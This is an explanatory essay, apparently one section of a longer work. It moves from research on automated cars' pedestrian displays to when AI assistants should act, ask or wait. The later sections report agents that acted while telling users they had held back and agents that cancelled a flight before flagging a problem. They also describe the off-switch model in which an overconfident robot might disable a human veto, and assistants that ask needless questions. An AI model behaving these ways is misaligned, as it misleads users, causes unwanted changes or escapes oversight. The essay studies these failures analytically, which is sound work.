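The automated car always stopped for the participant, and the light helped her recognise this sooner. But the light gave her no information about the human-driven car on her right, which still had priority over her.

The instructions for these trials told participants that the light strip would blink when the car intended to let them cross, so the ratings show how people respond to a light whose meaning they already know. Colley and colleagues nevertheless write that they did not explain the light because they wanted to see whether people would understand it intuitively. They also conclude that one design can serve all three groups, because the light's effect on most ratings did not differ significantly between roles. That conclusion is less certain because drivers' and cyclists' timing changed in opposite directions.

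In the online survey, 80% of respondents said they felt safer around a driverless car with a display, while 15% felt less safe. With a display, the share who would wait for the car to stop before crossing fell from 41% to 30%, and the share who would cross immediately rose from under 1% to 8.5%. The survey presents this as greater confidence, but crossing immediately in front of an approaching car isn't necessarily a good decision. Respondents all answered the crossing question first for a car without a display, then read about eHMIs and answered it again, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

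### When the display is wrong

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when a display shows that a car will yield but the car doesn't. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each did 50 trials in a room with a single-lane road projected around them. The car came round a corner at 48 km/h. The display, a white light band, pulsed during most of the trials in which the car yielded, and participants knew what the light meant.

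The light came on 18 times in the first 36 trials, and the car yielded every time. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the participants less than three seconds later. Thirty-five percent of participants walked onto the road. Some of them noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. Others were more than a metre into the road when it passed, so in the simulation it hit them.

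The 35% is out of 53 participants. The team had excluded seven others who often walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding, so those who remained were the more careful ones. In the normal trials, a yielding car lost 8 to 11 km/h in its first second of braking, so participants could have checked the light by watching the car a little longer.

For about half the participants, the light normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the rest a second after. The early light made people cross sooner in normal trials, but the two groups did not differ significantly at the first failure. Average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 during the failures. It recovered in the next trials, but people waited longer to enter the road than they had before the first failure.

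Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that the same thing could happen without a fault. A car might turn on its display because it is going to stop for someone further down the road, and a nearer pedestrian might think the signal is for her.

### One car's signal and another car's lane

Later work has shown that even an accurate display can mislead the people it is meant for. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual road with two lanes of automated cars, and tracked their eye movements. The cars travelled at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. The cars in each lane showed nothing, a description of what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop").

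People could be misled only in trials where a car in one lane yielded and signaled this with a message, while the cars in the other lane did not yield. Ye and colleagues counted a pedestrian as misled if she spent less than a set minimum time looking at the non-yielding cars and also less than a set minimum time waiting for them. They based the minimums on trials in which the yielding car had no display. The table gives the share of people misled.

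| Non-yielding lane | Message on the yielding car | Others show nothing | Others show "Driving" | Others show "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | "Braking" | 15.6% | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| Far | "Walk" | 42.2% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Near | "Braking" | 11.1% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Near | "Walk" | 53.3% | 8.9% | 46.7% |

When the non-yielding cars had no display, "Walk" misled about half the participants and "Braking" misled 11% to 16%. This is probably because a pedestrian who obeys "Walk" has to cross both lanes, so she may assume the message covers both. "Braking" describes only the car displaying it, so she still has to check what the others are doing.

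Adding displays to the non-yielding cars did not reliably keep participants from being misled. It nearly eliminated the misleading effect of "Walk" when the danger was in the far lane. But almost half of participants were still misled when a car in the far lane showed "Walk", even though the cars about to pass directly in front of them showed "Stop". "Braking" misled more people about the far lane when the cars there had displays than when they had none. Each result comes from 45 people, and no simple rule explains them all.

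"Misled" here means that someone paid too little attention, not that a car hit her. People who understood a message quickly and decided correctly could also fall below the attention minimums. With a display only in the near lane, pedestrians waited an average of 7.6 seconds when it gave instructions and 8.9 seconds when it gave descriptions, compared with 11.7 seconds when neither lane had a display.

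But another measure also suggests that the displays increase danger. Ye and colleagues recorded the time between a pedestrian leaving the near lane's conflict area and the next car reaching it. This averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with them, depending on the combination. They treat anything below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. When both lanes had displays, average waits rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, so the displays no longer saved time.

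Cars could exchange information so that each display reflects conditions in both lanes. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 people on a virtual two-lane road in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*. With separate displays, an automated car projected a green zebra crossing as soon as it had stopped. With linked displays, it projected a red crossing, which turned green once the other lane was safe too.

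Linking the displays did not reduce collisions. There were 7 in the 96 trials without displays, 10 with separate displays and 12 with linked ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Three people attributed a collision to misunderstanding the separate displays, thinking that green applied to the whole street. One of them had learned about linked displays beforehand and assumed that these were linked too. The red crossing also confused people, because they took both a stopped car and a zebra crossing as signs that they could walk. Some therefore crossed on red, while others refused to enter the road at all.

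In ten of the 29 collisions, people had assumed that a vehicle, particularly an automated one, would stop or slow for them. Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would come to expect this, and a display could strengthen the expectation even when it is switched off.

### Showing a message only when it is needed

A display can distract a pedestrian who already understands what the car is doing. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, therefore built one that stays blank unless the car and the pedestrian seem to have conflicting ideas about who goes first. The software begins by calculating the acceleration that would bring her to the crossing point at the same moment as the car:

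acceleration needed = 2 × (d − v × T) / T²

Here d is her distance from the point where their paths cross, v is her speed and T is the time until the car gets there. Suppose the car is 3 seconds away and she is walking at 1.4 metres per second. If she is 3 metres from the crossing point, the result is −0.27 metres per second squared. She would have to slow down to arrive at the same time as the car, so she will probably go first. If she is 6 metres away, the result is +0.4, which means she would have to speed up, so she will probably let the car pass.

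The software makes the same calculation for the car, using the time until the pedestrian reaches the point. Sun and colleagues used 275 encounters from drone recordings of German junctions to set the dividing line between going and yielding. The method classified about 95% of the recorded moments correctly.

If one party seems to be going and the other yielding, the display stays blank. If both seem to be yielding, a deadlock is likely, and the car can show "WALK". If both seem to be going, it can show "DON'T WALK". In practice, the boundaries are gradual. The software combines a score between 0 and 1 for each party, s₁ and s₂, into a measure of agreement:

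agreement = s₁ × (1 − s₂) + s₂ × (1 − s₁)

Scores of 0.98 and 0.03 give an agreement of 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so no message appears. Two scores of 0.9 give an agreement of only 0.18.

Thirty-two people tried the system in virtual reality. The researchers compared it with no display and with a conventional display that came on whenever the car was within 25 metres. The results below are for when the car yielded.

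| Measure | No display | On within 25 m | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first look to crossing | 6.90 s | 5.44 s | 4.79 s |
| Time spent hesitating | 5.62 s | 4.23 s | 3.45 s |
| Feeling of safety (0 to 10) | 6.44 | 7.47 | 7.66 |
| Attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.31 | 6.25 | 7.00 |

The selective display appeared in all of these trials, so its advantage in them came from better timing rather than fewer messages. When the car did not yield, the display appeared in only 17 of 32 trials.

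Sun and colleagues report that the conventional display helped some pedestrians and may have made others hesitate. They infer this from a wider spread of results, but the standard deviation of the time to start crossing was 2.52 seconds with that display and 2.45 seconds with no display, which hardly supports the inference. They don't identify any group that the selective display failed to help.

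The experiment also couldn't reveal some likely failures of the selective display. The researchers told everyone to cross as quickly as possible, so nobody was standing at the kerb waiting for a friend. If a car slows for a pedestrian who is waiting, the software may classify both parties as yielding and show her "WALK". A visual message doesn't help a blind pedestrian. A blank display is ambiguous, since it could mean that the software has classified the situation as clear or that it hasn't detected the pedestrian.

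The selective display still gives instructions. A human-driven car was also approaching in the other lane, and Sun and colleagues measured the gap between when that car and the pedestrian were expected to reach the point where their paths crossed. A larger gap is safer. In the trials where the automated car did not yield, half of the gaps were between about 2 and 5 seconds without a display, 1.7 and 4.5 with the selective display, and 1.4 and 3.8 with the conventional one. The selective display seems to have reduced the danger from the other lane compared with a conventional display, but not compared with no display.

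### When a signal deserves belief

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. A light that signals that a vehicle is yielding is cheap talk if the software can turn it on without braking.

Cheap talk can still be useful. In the earlier game of chicken, when the car and the pedestrian both chose at random, they lost an average of 10 seconds between them, mostly because both yielded. If the car shows that it will yield and the pedestrian believes it, she goes first and their combined loss falls to 5 seconds. The car also has nothing to gain by deceiving her, because if it is going to drive on, it does better when she stays on the kerb.

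A message that the car is going first is less credible. If the pedestrian believes it, she waits and the car saves 5 seconds, so even a car that would have yielded benefits from sending it. Because every car benefits from showing "Don't walk", she can't tell from the message which cars would have kept going. Using the message to hold her back when she has priority would be bullying.

The main risk with a yielding signal is therefore error, either because the system has failed or because the signal is for someone else. How reliable would it have to be before she could sensibly step out without checking? Suppose that a collision is as bad for her as losing 10,000 seconds, and that watching the car for one more second would reveal any mistake. She should watch if

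probability that the signal is wrong × 10,000 > 1

which means whenever the signal is wrong more than once in 10,000 times.

Pedestrians can't establish that level of reliability from a few good experiences. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate, puts the chance that the next signal will be wrong after n correct ones at 1 in n + 2. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants had seen 18 correct signals, which gives a chance of 1 in 20. They would have needed to see nearly 10,000 correct signals before it made sense to stop checking.

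Braking is a more believable sign than a light that a car will yield, because braking delays the car and makes it easier to stop. A car that needs 22 metres to stop from 48 km/h needs less than 4 metres once it has slowed to 20 km/h. Designers can make a light nearly as believable by connecting it to the brakes, so that it comes on only when the car is slowing, and by preventing the car from speeding up again while the light is on.

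The drawback is that the signal comes later. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants complained that the light appeared at the last second, and the team recommends showing it when the car is three to five seconds away. But if the light comes on before the car brakes, a pedestrian can't yet check it against the car's movement. Designers could avoid this problem by making the car brake earlier as well, which would make both the light and the movement easier to read in time.

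Connecting the light to the brakes would have prevented the failure that Kaleefathullah and colleagues staged. It wouldn't help a pedestrian who thinks a signal meant for someone else is meant for her, or one who assumes that the car in the next lane is stopping too.

### Virtual streets and young pedestrians

Most of these findings come from virtual reality, where mistakes don't injure anyone. In Tran and colleagues' study, people collided with a car in about one trial in ten, far more often than they would on a real street. In 13 of the 29 collisions, they had misjudged distance or time, partly because of the limits of the simulation. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven participants, each of whom had walked in front of non-yielding cars at least seven times. Researchers can use virtual reality to compare how much different displays confuse people, but not to estimate how many people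 would walk out in front of a real car.

The participants were also young, with nobody over 30 in Colley and colleagues' or Ye and colleagues' experiments and nobody over 35 in Kaleefathullah and colleagues'. Older people may see a display less well or cross more slowly after trusting it. Children may follow an instruction more literally.

People in a laboratory know that the display is there. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had to make their light band brighter because some people in pilot tests didn't notice it, and they warn that pedestrians with no instructions might overlook one. If so, a display in real traffic would help fewer people than the laboratory results suggest and also mislead fewer, at least at first.

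Experience could make either effect stronger. Colley and colleagues' scenes lasted 20 to 30 seconds, in a session of about 75 minutes. A session that long is enough to learn what a light means, but a person who meets these cars every day for a year could become much more trusting, or stop looking at the displays. Like many experiments in this field, Kaleefathullah and colleagues' also had only one car and one lane. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that such experiments miss one of the main dangers.

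Sun and colleagues list three field experiments that used real vehicles, including one on a test track, all published between 2023 and 2025. Experimenters can't ethically use a real vehicle at full speed to recreate the failure Kaleefathullah and colleagues studied, so evidence about the worst cases will probably keep coming from simulators.

### Standards and deployment

In 2018, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TR 23049, a technical report on visual communication from automated vehicles. The report provides information but sets no requirements. In 2026, Colley and colleagues still described ISO's work as first efforts towards a standard, and researchers disagree about which features a display should have.

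Little about the design of these displays is settled, and the experiments used different ones. Colley and colleagues' car pulsed cyan when it yielded, Kaleefathullah and colleagues' pulsed white, and Tran and colleagues' showed a cyan pattern that swept inwards, followed by a projected crossing. Many researchers favour cyan because it has no existing meaning in traffic. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants wanted red or amber because they are easier to see, but those colours already signal braking and turning. Another participant said the signals should be the same on all automated vehicles, or they would be too hard to learn.

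Mercedes-Benz's F 015 concept car projects a zebra crossing onto the road, which is in effect an instruction to walk. Colley and colleagues expect that even under a common standard, manufacturers will keep some freedom over how their displays look, as they do with indicators, which may flash as a whole or light up in sequence.

Those variations are harmless because every indicator means the same thing. A standard for yielding lights would have to define the light's meaning as well as its colour. It could require that the light describe only the car's own movement and come on no earlier than the brakes, and that the car stay slow or stopped while it is lit. It would also have to specify what the display shows when the car has stopped for somebody else. Without these rules, two manufacturers could use identical cyan lights, one to show that the car is braking and the other to show that it has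 merely detected a pedestrian.

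## When a software assistant should act, ask or wait

A software assistant told to "clear my Friday" faces much the same problem as a car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb. It can freeze, by refusing or repeatedly asking questions when it could have gone ahead safely, or overreach, by acting on a guess it could have checked. Overreach resembles bullying because the user suffers the consequences of a wrong guess. But the user may not know that the assistant guessed, whereas a pedestrian who jumps back from a car knows what happened.

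An assistant can usually ask in words, while a car can only signal to a pedestrian and watch her reaction. The assistant often has more time as well. The meetings can stay in the calendar until Thursday, but a car 20 metres from a crossing has a few seconds. However, an assistant may act while nobody is watching, whereas a pedestrian can see the car coming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports how long the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked something or got interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

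### What a question is worth

As an invented example, suppose an assistant assigns probability p to its reading of a request being right. Acting on that reading is worth 10 to the user if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. Asking her reveals the right reading but subtracts 2 for the time and attention it takes. Doing nothing is worth 0.

value of acting = 10 × p − 20 × (1 − p)

value of asking = 10 − 2 = 8

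At 70% confidence, acting is worth 1 and asking is worth 8, so the assistant should ask. Acting is better only above about 93%. Like the car's rule for slowing down, this one weighs the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, against the cost of being careful:

ask if (1 − p) × (10 + 20) > 2

The user loses 30 units in total from a mistake, because she suffers 20 units of damage and also misses the 10 she would have gained from the right reading. Making mistakes less harmful therefore lowers the threshold less than one might expect. If a wrong action does only 1 unit of damage, the total loss is still 11 and the threshold falls to about 82%. If it does 1,000 units, perhaps by deleting the only copy of a file, the threshold rises to about 99.8%.

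Being able to correct a mistake makes a bigger difference. Suppose the user notices a wrong action, undoing it lowers the value to her by 1, and the assistant then does what she wanted. At 70% confidence, acting is now worth 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 9.7. Acting beats asking at any level of confidence, since even an action sure to be wrong would leave her with 9. An assistant can therefore draft an email without first asking what tone she wants. Cancelling a meeting is harder to undo, because everyone invited gets a notice and may fill the slot. The calculation also depends on her noticing the mistake in time, which is less likely if she isn't watching.

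Sometimes the assistant should wait. Suppose there is an even chance that another cue, such as a flight booking for Friday, will arrive by the evening and show what she meant. If nothing arrives, the assistant asks then. Waiting avoids the question half the time, so it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9, minus a penalty for the delay. It beats asking at once if that penalty is less than 1. The assistant should tell her that it is waiting, or she may wait for it to finish while it waits for her to say more.

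### The off-switch game

A user can also check an assistant by approving or vetoing what it proposes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine would have any reason to allow this. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot's only goal is to benefit her, but it is unsure of U. She knows U, although she can't write out all her preferences in advance. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

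If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot therefore ends up with U or 0, whichever is larger. On average, this can't be worse than always acting or never acting:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the possible values of U, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each. In the earlier example, U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, so acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1. If the person can veto the action, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the average rises to 7. The veto is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it harming. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by asking a rational person.

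The veto is worth 7 with nothing subtracted for it here, while the question was worth 8 even after subtracting 2 for asking. The veto is worth less because it stops the wrong action without telling the assistant the right one. If 2 were subtracted for the veto too, it would be worth only 5. "Which meetings do you mean?" is therefore a better question than "May I cancel these four?", unless a user who says no also explains why.

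The robot accepts the veto because it is uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that in their model, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct. They warn that the result may not hold if the robot can learn about U in some other way, because it might then disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself.

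### When the person errs or stops reading

Nobody would want a driverless car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone to preschool. With this example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the case for a veto depends on the person using it well. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out what a veto is worth when the person makes the right choice only with some probability, r. With the numbers above,

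value of the veto = 0.7 × r × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 20 = 13r − 6

Acting at once is worth 1, so giving the user a veto is better if she chooses correctly more than about 54% of the time. If the assistant is 95% confident, that threshold rises to about 90%. The higher threshold makes sense when the assistant's confidence is justified. If it isn't, the assistant will skip the check when it most needs one.

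An inattentive person poses a different problem because her mistakes are all approvals of bad actions. If she approves every action, good or bad, the veto is worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting without asking, and clicking still takes her time.

Claude Code's users may be close to this. By default, the program used to ask them to approve each action, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably safe. But in a coding study commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session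 to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If a user caught 13.6% of the bad actions in the example and approved every good one, the veto would be worth about 1.8. That is less than the 2 subtracted for her attention, so she would be better off if the assistant acted without asking. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting her own files. Anthropic was also explaining why it had replaced most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

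The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, which may explain much of the difference. People may also pay more attention to a few important questions than to many small ones. If so, a needless question not only takes time to answer but also makes the user less likely to read the next one properly.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

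An assistant can follow these rules only if it notices that a request is ambiguous and then responds to the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested these two abilities separately in ten language models, the kind of system behind most AI assistants. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. A question such as "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

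When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models the questions themselves, typically more than 95% of responses contained an answer. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

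Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% partly reflects a general tendency to label questions that way. Answering was not necessarily a mistake, because a wrong guess about a film does little harm, and a model can often do better than ask by naming all three actresses. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. The study shows that a model can recognise ambiguity without asking about it, but not what models do when a mistake has serious consequences.

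Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, come closer to that. They tested 17 newer models as agents with simulated tools, such as email, file storage or a booking system, on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, everything is in order and the agent should act. In the other, the researchers changed one detail so that the agent should refuse or ask, for example by removing a necessary fact or making two records contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

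The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and held back in 59.1% of those where they should not have. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap between the two rates, at 91.7% and 43.6%. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting.

The table shows what the agents did when they should have held back.

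| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so, or asked | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Held back but did not say that anything was wrong | 17.8% |
| Acted, but told the user that it had held back | 2.6% |

The last group is small, but it is the most worrying because the user has no reason to look for damage. Silence is less harmful, though it can cause the kind of deadlock described earlier.

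Some agents noticed the problem too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that her rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They could have looked for a new seat first. Looking something up changes nothing, so an agent can often get information more safely than a car that has to edge towards a lane line to see how a driver reacts. But agents don't always use what they find. In the tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned evidence of it.

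By the earlier calculation, an agent should need more confidence before it changes something than before it writes a report. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the models they tested behave this way. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

The test scores a refusal and a question equally, although refusing loses the whole benefit of the task and asking loses only a little. An AI system generated the tasks, though three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and each judged at least 94% well designed. Newer models may score higher, but being more capable in general doesn't guarantee it. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

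### When a question still helps

In a long task, the value of a question also depends on when the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Asking at the start can be wasteful too, because the agent may find the answer in the files it is about to read.

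Gulati and colleagues measured this effect with 84 tasks from three existing tests. They removed a piece of information from each task's instructions, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally took, without waiting for the agents to ask. They also ran each task with full instructions and with the information missing throughout. With four models and three attempts each time, there were more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to computer code.

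| Missing information | Test | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Which data to use | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the midpoint. A wrong guess about the goal spoils all the work that follows, while a wrong guess about the data affects only the steps that use them. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the data stays useful until about halfway. That overstates the benefit on MCP-Atlas, where the advantage at the midpoint was 0.36 against 0.33, a difference of about one case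 out of 28.

They also say that supplying the information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. The code repair results contradict this, since agents that got the information even 90% of the way through the task did clearly better than those that never got it. Late corrections may be more useful there because a programmer can often change finished code. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, too few to fix an exact deadline. The third test, a set of simulated office tasks, adds little because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. The safest conclusion is that agents should check the goal before they build anything on it.

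The researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All of these tasks had something missing, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much, though Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. Its timing was a clearer fault, because it asked after much of the work was done. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but the models differ in too many ways for this to show whose questions were better.

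### Training models to ask useful questions

An assistant may hesitate because a task is difficult or because the request is unclear, but asking the user helps mainly when the request is unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two causes using only instructions to the model. At each step, the model gives one number for its confidence in the next action and another for its uncertainty about the request, and it asks only when that uncertainty is high. On simulated household tasks, half of them with missing details, this improved the accuracy of its decisions to ask (measured by F1) by 73% and 36% over two methods that used a single number.

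Other researchers train the model itself. They reward a question according to its information gain, which is how much the reply improves the model's chance of finding the right answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, calculate it in a method called CIGAsk:

information gain = log P(right answer | with the reply) − log P(right answer | without the reply)

If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the question is so vague that the reply reveals nothing, the gain is zero. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training estimates these probabilities, so the model being trained can't increase its reward by changing its own estimates. CIGAsk also adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks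 about a clear one.

The main test used questions about financial tables, such as one that asks for an amount without specifying 2018 or 2019. Before this training, the model never asked for clarification. Afterwards, it did so for 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers were much closer to the correct ones.

Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so the 26% applies to the other 84%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. With the earlier numbers, asking could still be worthwhile. A guess between two years is worth −5, so each useful request gains 13 and together they gain about 1,800, while the unnecessary ones lose about 440. If a wrong answer does only 1 unit of damage, the useful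 requests gain about 490, hardly more than the unnecessary ones lose.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward to train a separate model that monitors a customer-service agent and decides when to step in with a question. Across five agents, the trained model raised the success rate by 3.7% and added an average of only 0.3 steps. In a more detailed comparison, it asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent succeeded in 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without any questions. The untrained version asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent did slightly worse than with none. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another AI model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%. Apparently, a question can sound helpful without getting useful information. The differences are small, about two tasks in each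 of the two sets the researchers used.

In both studies, another AI model played the user, and it knew the true intent. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user reveal details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the assistant could have earned its reward by asking vague ones. Real users may misread a question, not know the answer, or get tired of replying, and neither study's reward accounts for that.

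### How often Claude Code stops to ask

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic used a Claude model to sort 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by task complexity. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. According to a summary of the study reposted on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* page, on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

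The study lists the most common reasons on each side, again as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
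| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed what they wanted | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were for unclear requests, although many of the choices between approaches probably also depended on what the user wanted. Requests for access are different because the assistant can't continue without access, however well it understands the task. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. Claude Code probably should have asked in some of these cases, but others may have involved problems nobody could have foreseen.

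New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead. They may also have been giving it harder tasks.

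These records can't show whether the questions were necessary. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect how often it stops. Judging a question requires knowing what the assistant would have done without asking, and whether that would have been right. The records are even less informative about questions it failed to ask. If it guessed wrong and the user didn't notice, the session looks like a success. A low rate of interruption could therefore mean that the assistant is doing well or that users aren't checking its work.

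To test whether an assistant asks too often, developers could have it privately record its best guess before each question, then compare the guess with the user's reply. If the guesses were right 95% of the time and mistakes were as serious as in the first example, it would be asking too often. To find questions it should have asked but didn't, developers could show users a sample of the choices it made without asking and see whether the users agreed with them.

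### What developers' guidelines say

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", and to control side effects (OpenAI, 2025). In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details by itself while being careful about effects in the real world.

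This broadly fits the calculation above, since it allows more guessing where mistakes do little harm. But "as appropriate" lets the model decide how sure it has to be. The February 2025 edition's headings, as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, pair asking questions with stating assumptions. An assistant that says "I've assumed you meant the client meetings" doesn't interrupt the user, but makes her more likely to notice a mistake while she can still correct it. If she can't undo an action, the assistant has to state its assumption before acting.

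Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. Its constitution for Claude also lists being "broadly safe" among the model's priorities, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model that follows this should accept a veto even when it is confident that it is right. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a sufficiently confident robot has a reason to bypass an unreliable person.

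In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic also uses a second program that reviews each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's working environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

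Asking before every irreversible action might not require many questions. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, the February study classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an assistant would ask about one question per 125 actions, few enough that a user might still read them. The figure depends on Claude's own judgment of which actions can be undone, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test and reverse most changes. An assistant that mostly answers email would have to ask far more often, or save its messages as drafts and let the user send them together.

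## Assistants that answer to several people

Nadia and Omar work on the same team and share an assistant that manages the team's only meeting room. Nadia tells it to book the room from two to three on Thursday for a client call. Omar tells it to book the same hour for a job interview. The assistant can't carry out both requests, and asking Nadia or Omar what they meant wouldn't help, because both requests are clear.

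A principal is a person or organisation that an assistant acts for. With one principal, the assistant mainly has to work out what that person wants. In a family, a team or a group chat, it also has to track who asked for what, whose instructions count and what each person may know. If Omar is interviewing a candidate for a post that the rest of the team doesn't know is vacant, the assistant can't settle the matter by telling Nadia why he needs the room. Nobody has asked the candidate whether she could come at four, either. She is a bystander, meaning someone who is affected by the assistant's actions but isn't its principal.

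### How well language models serve several users

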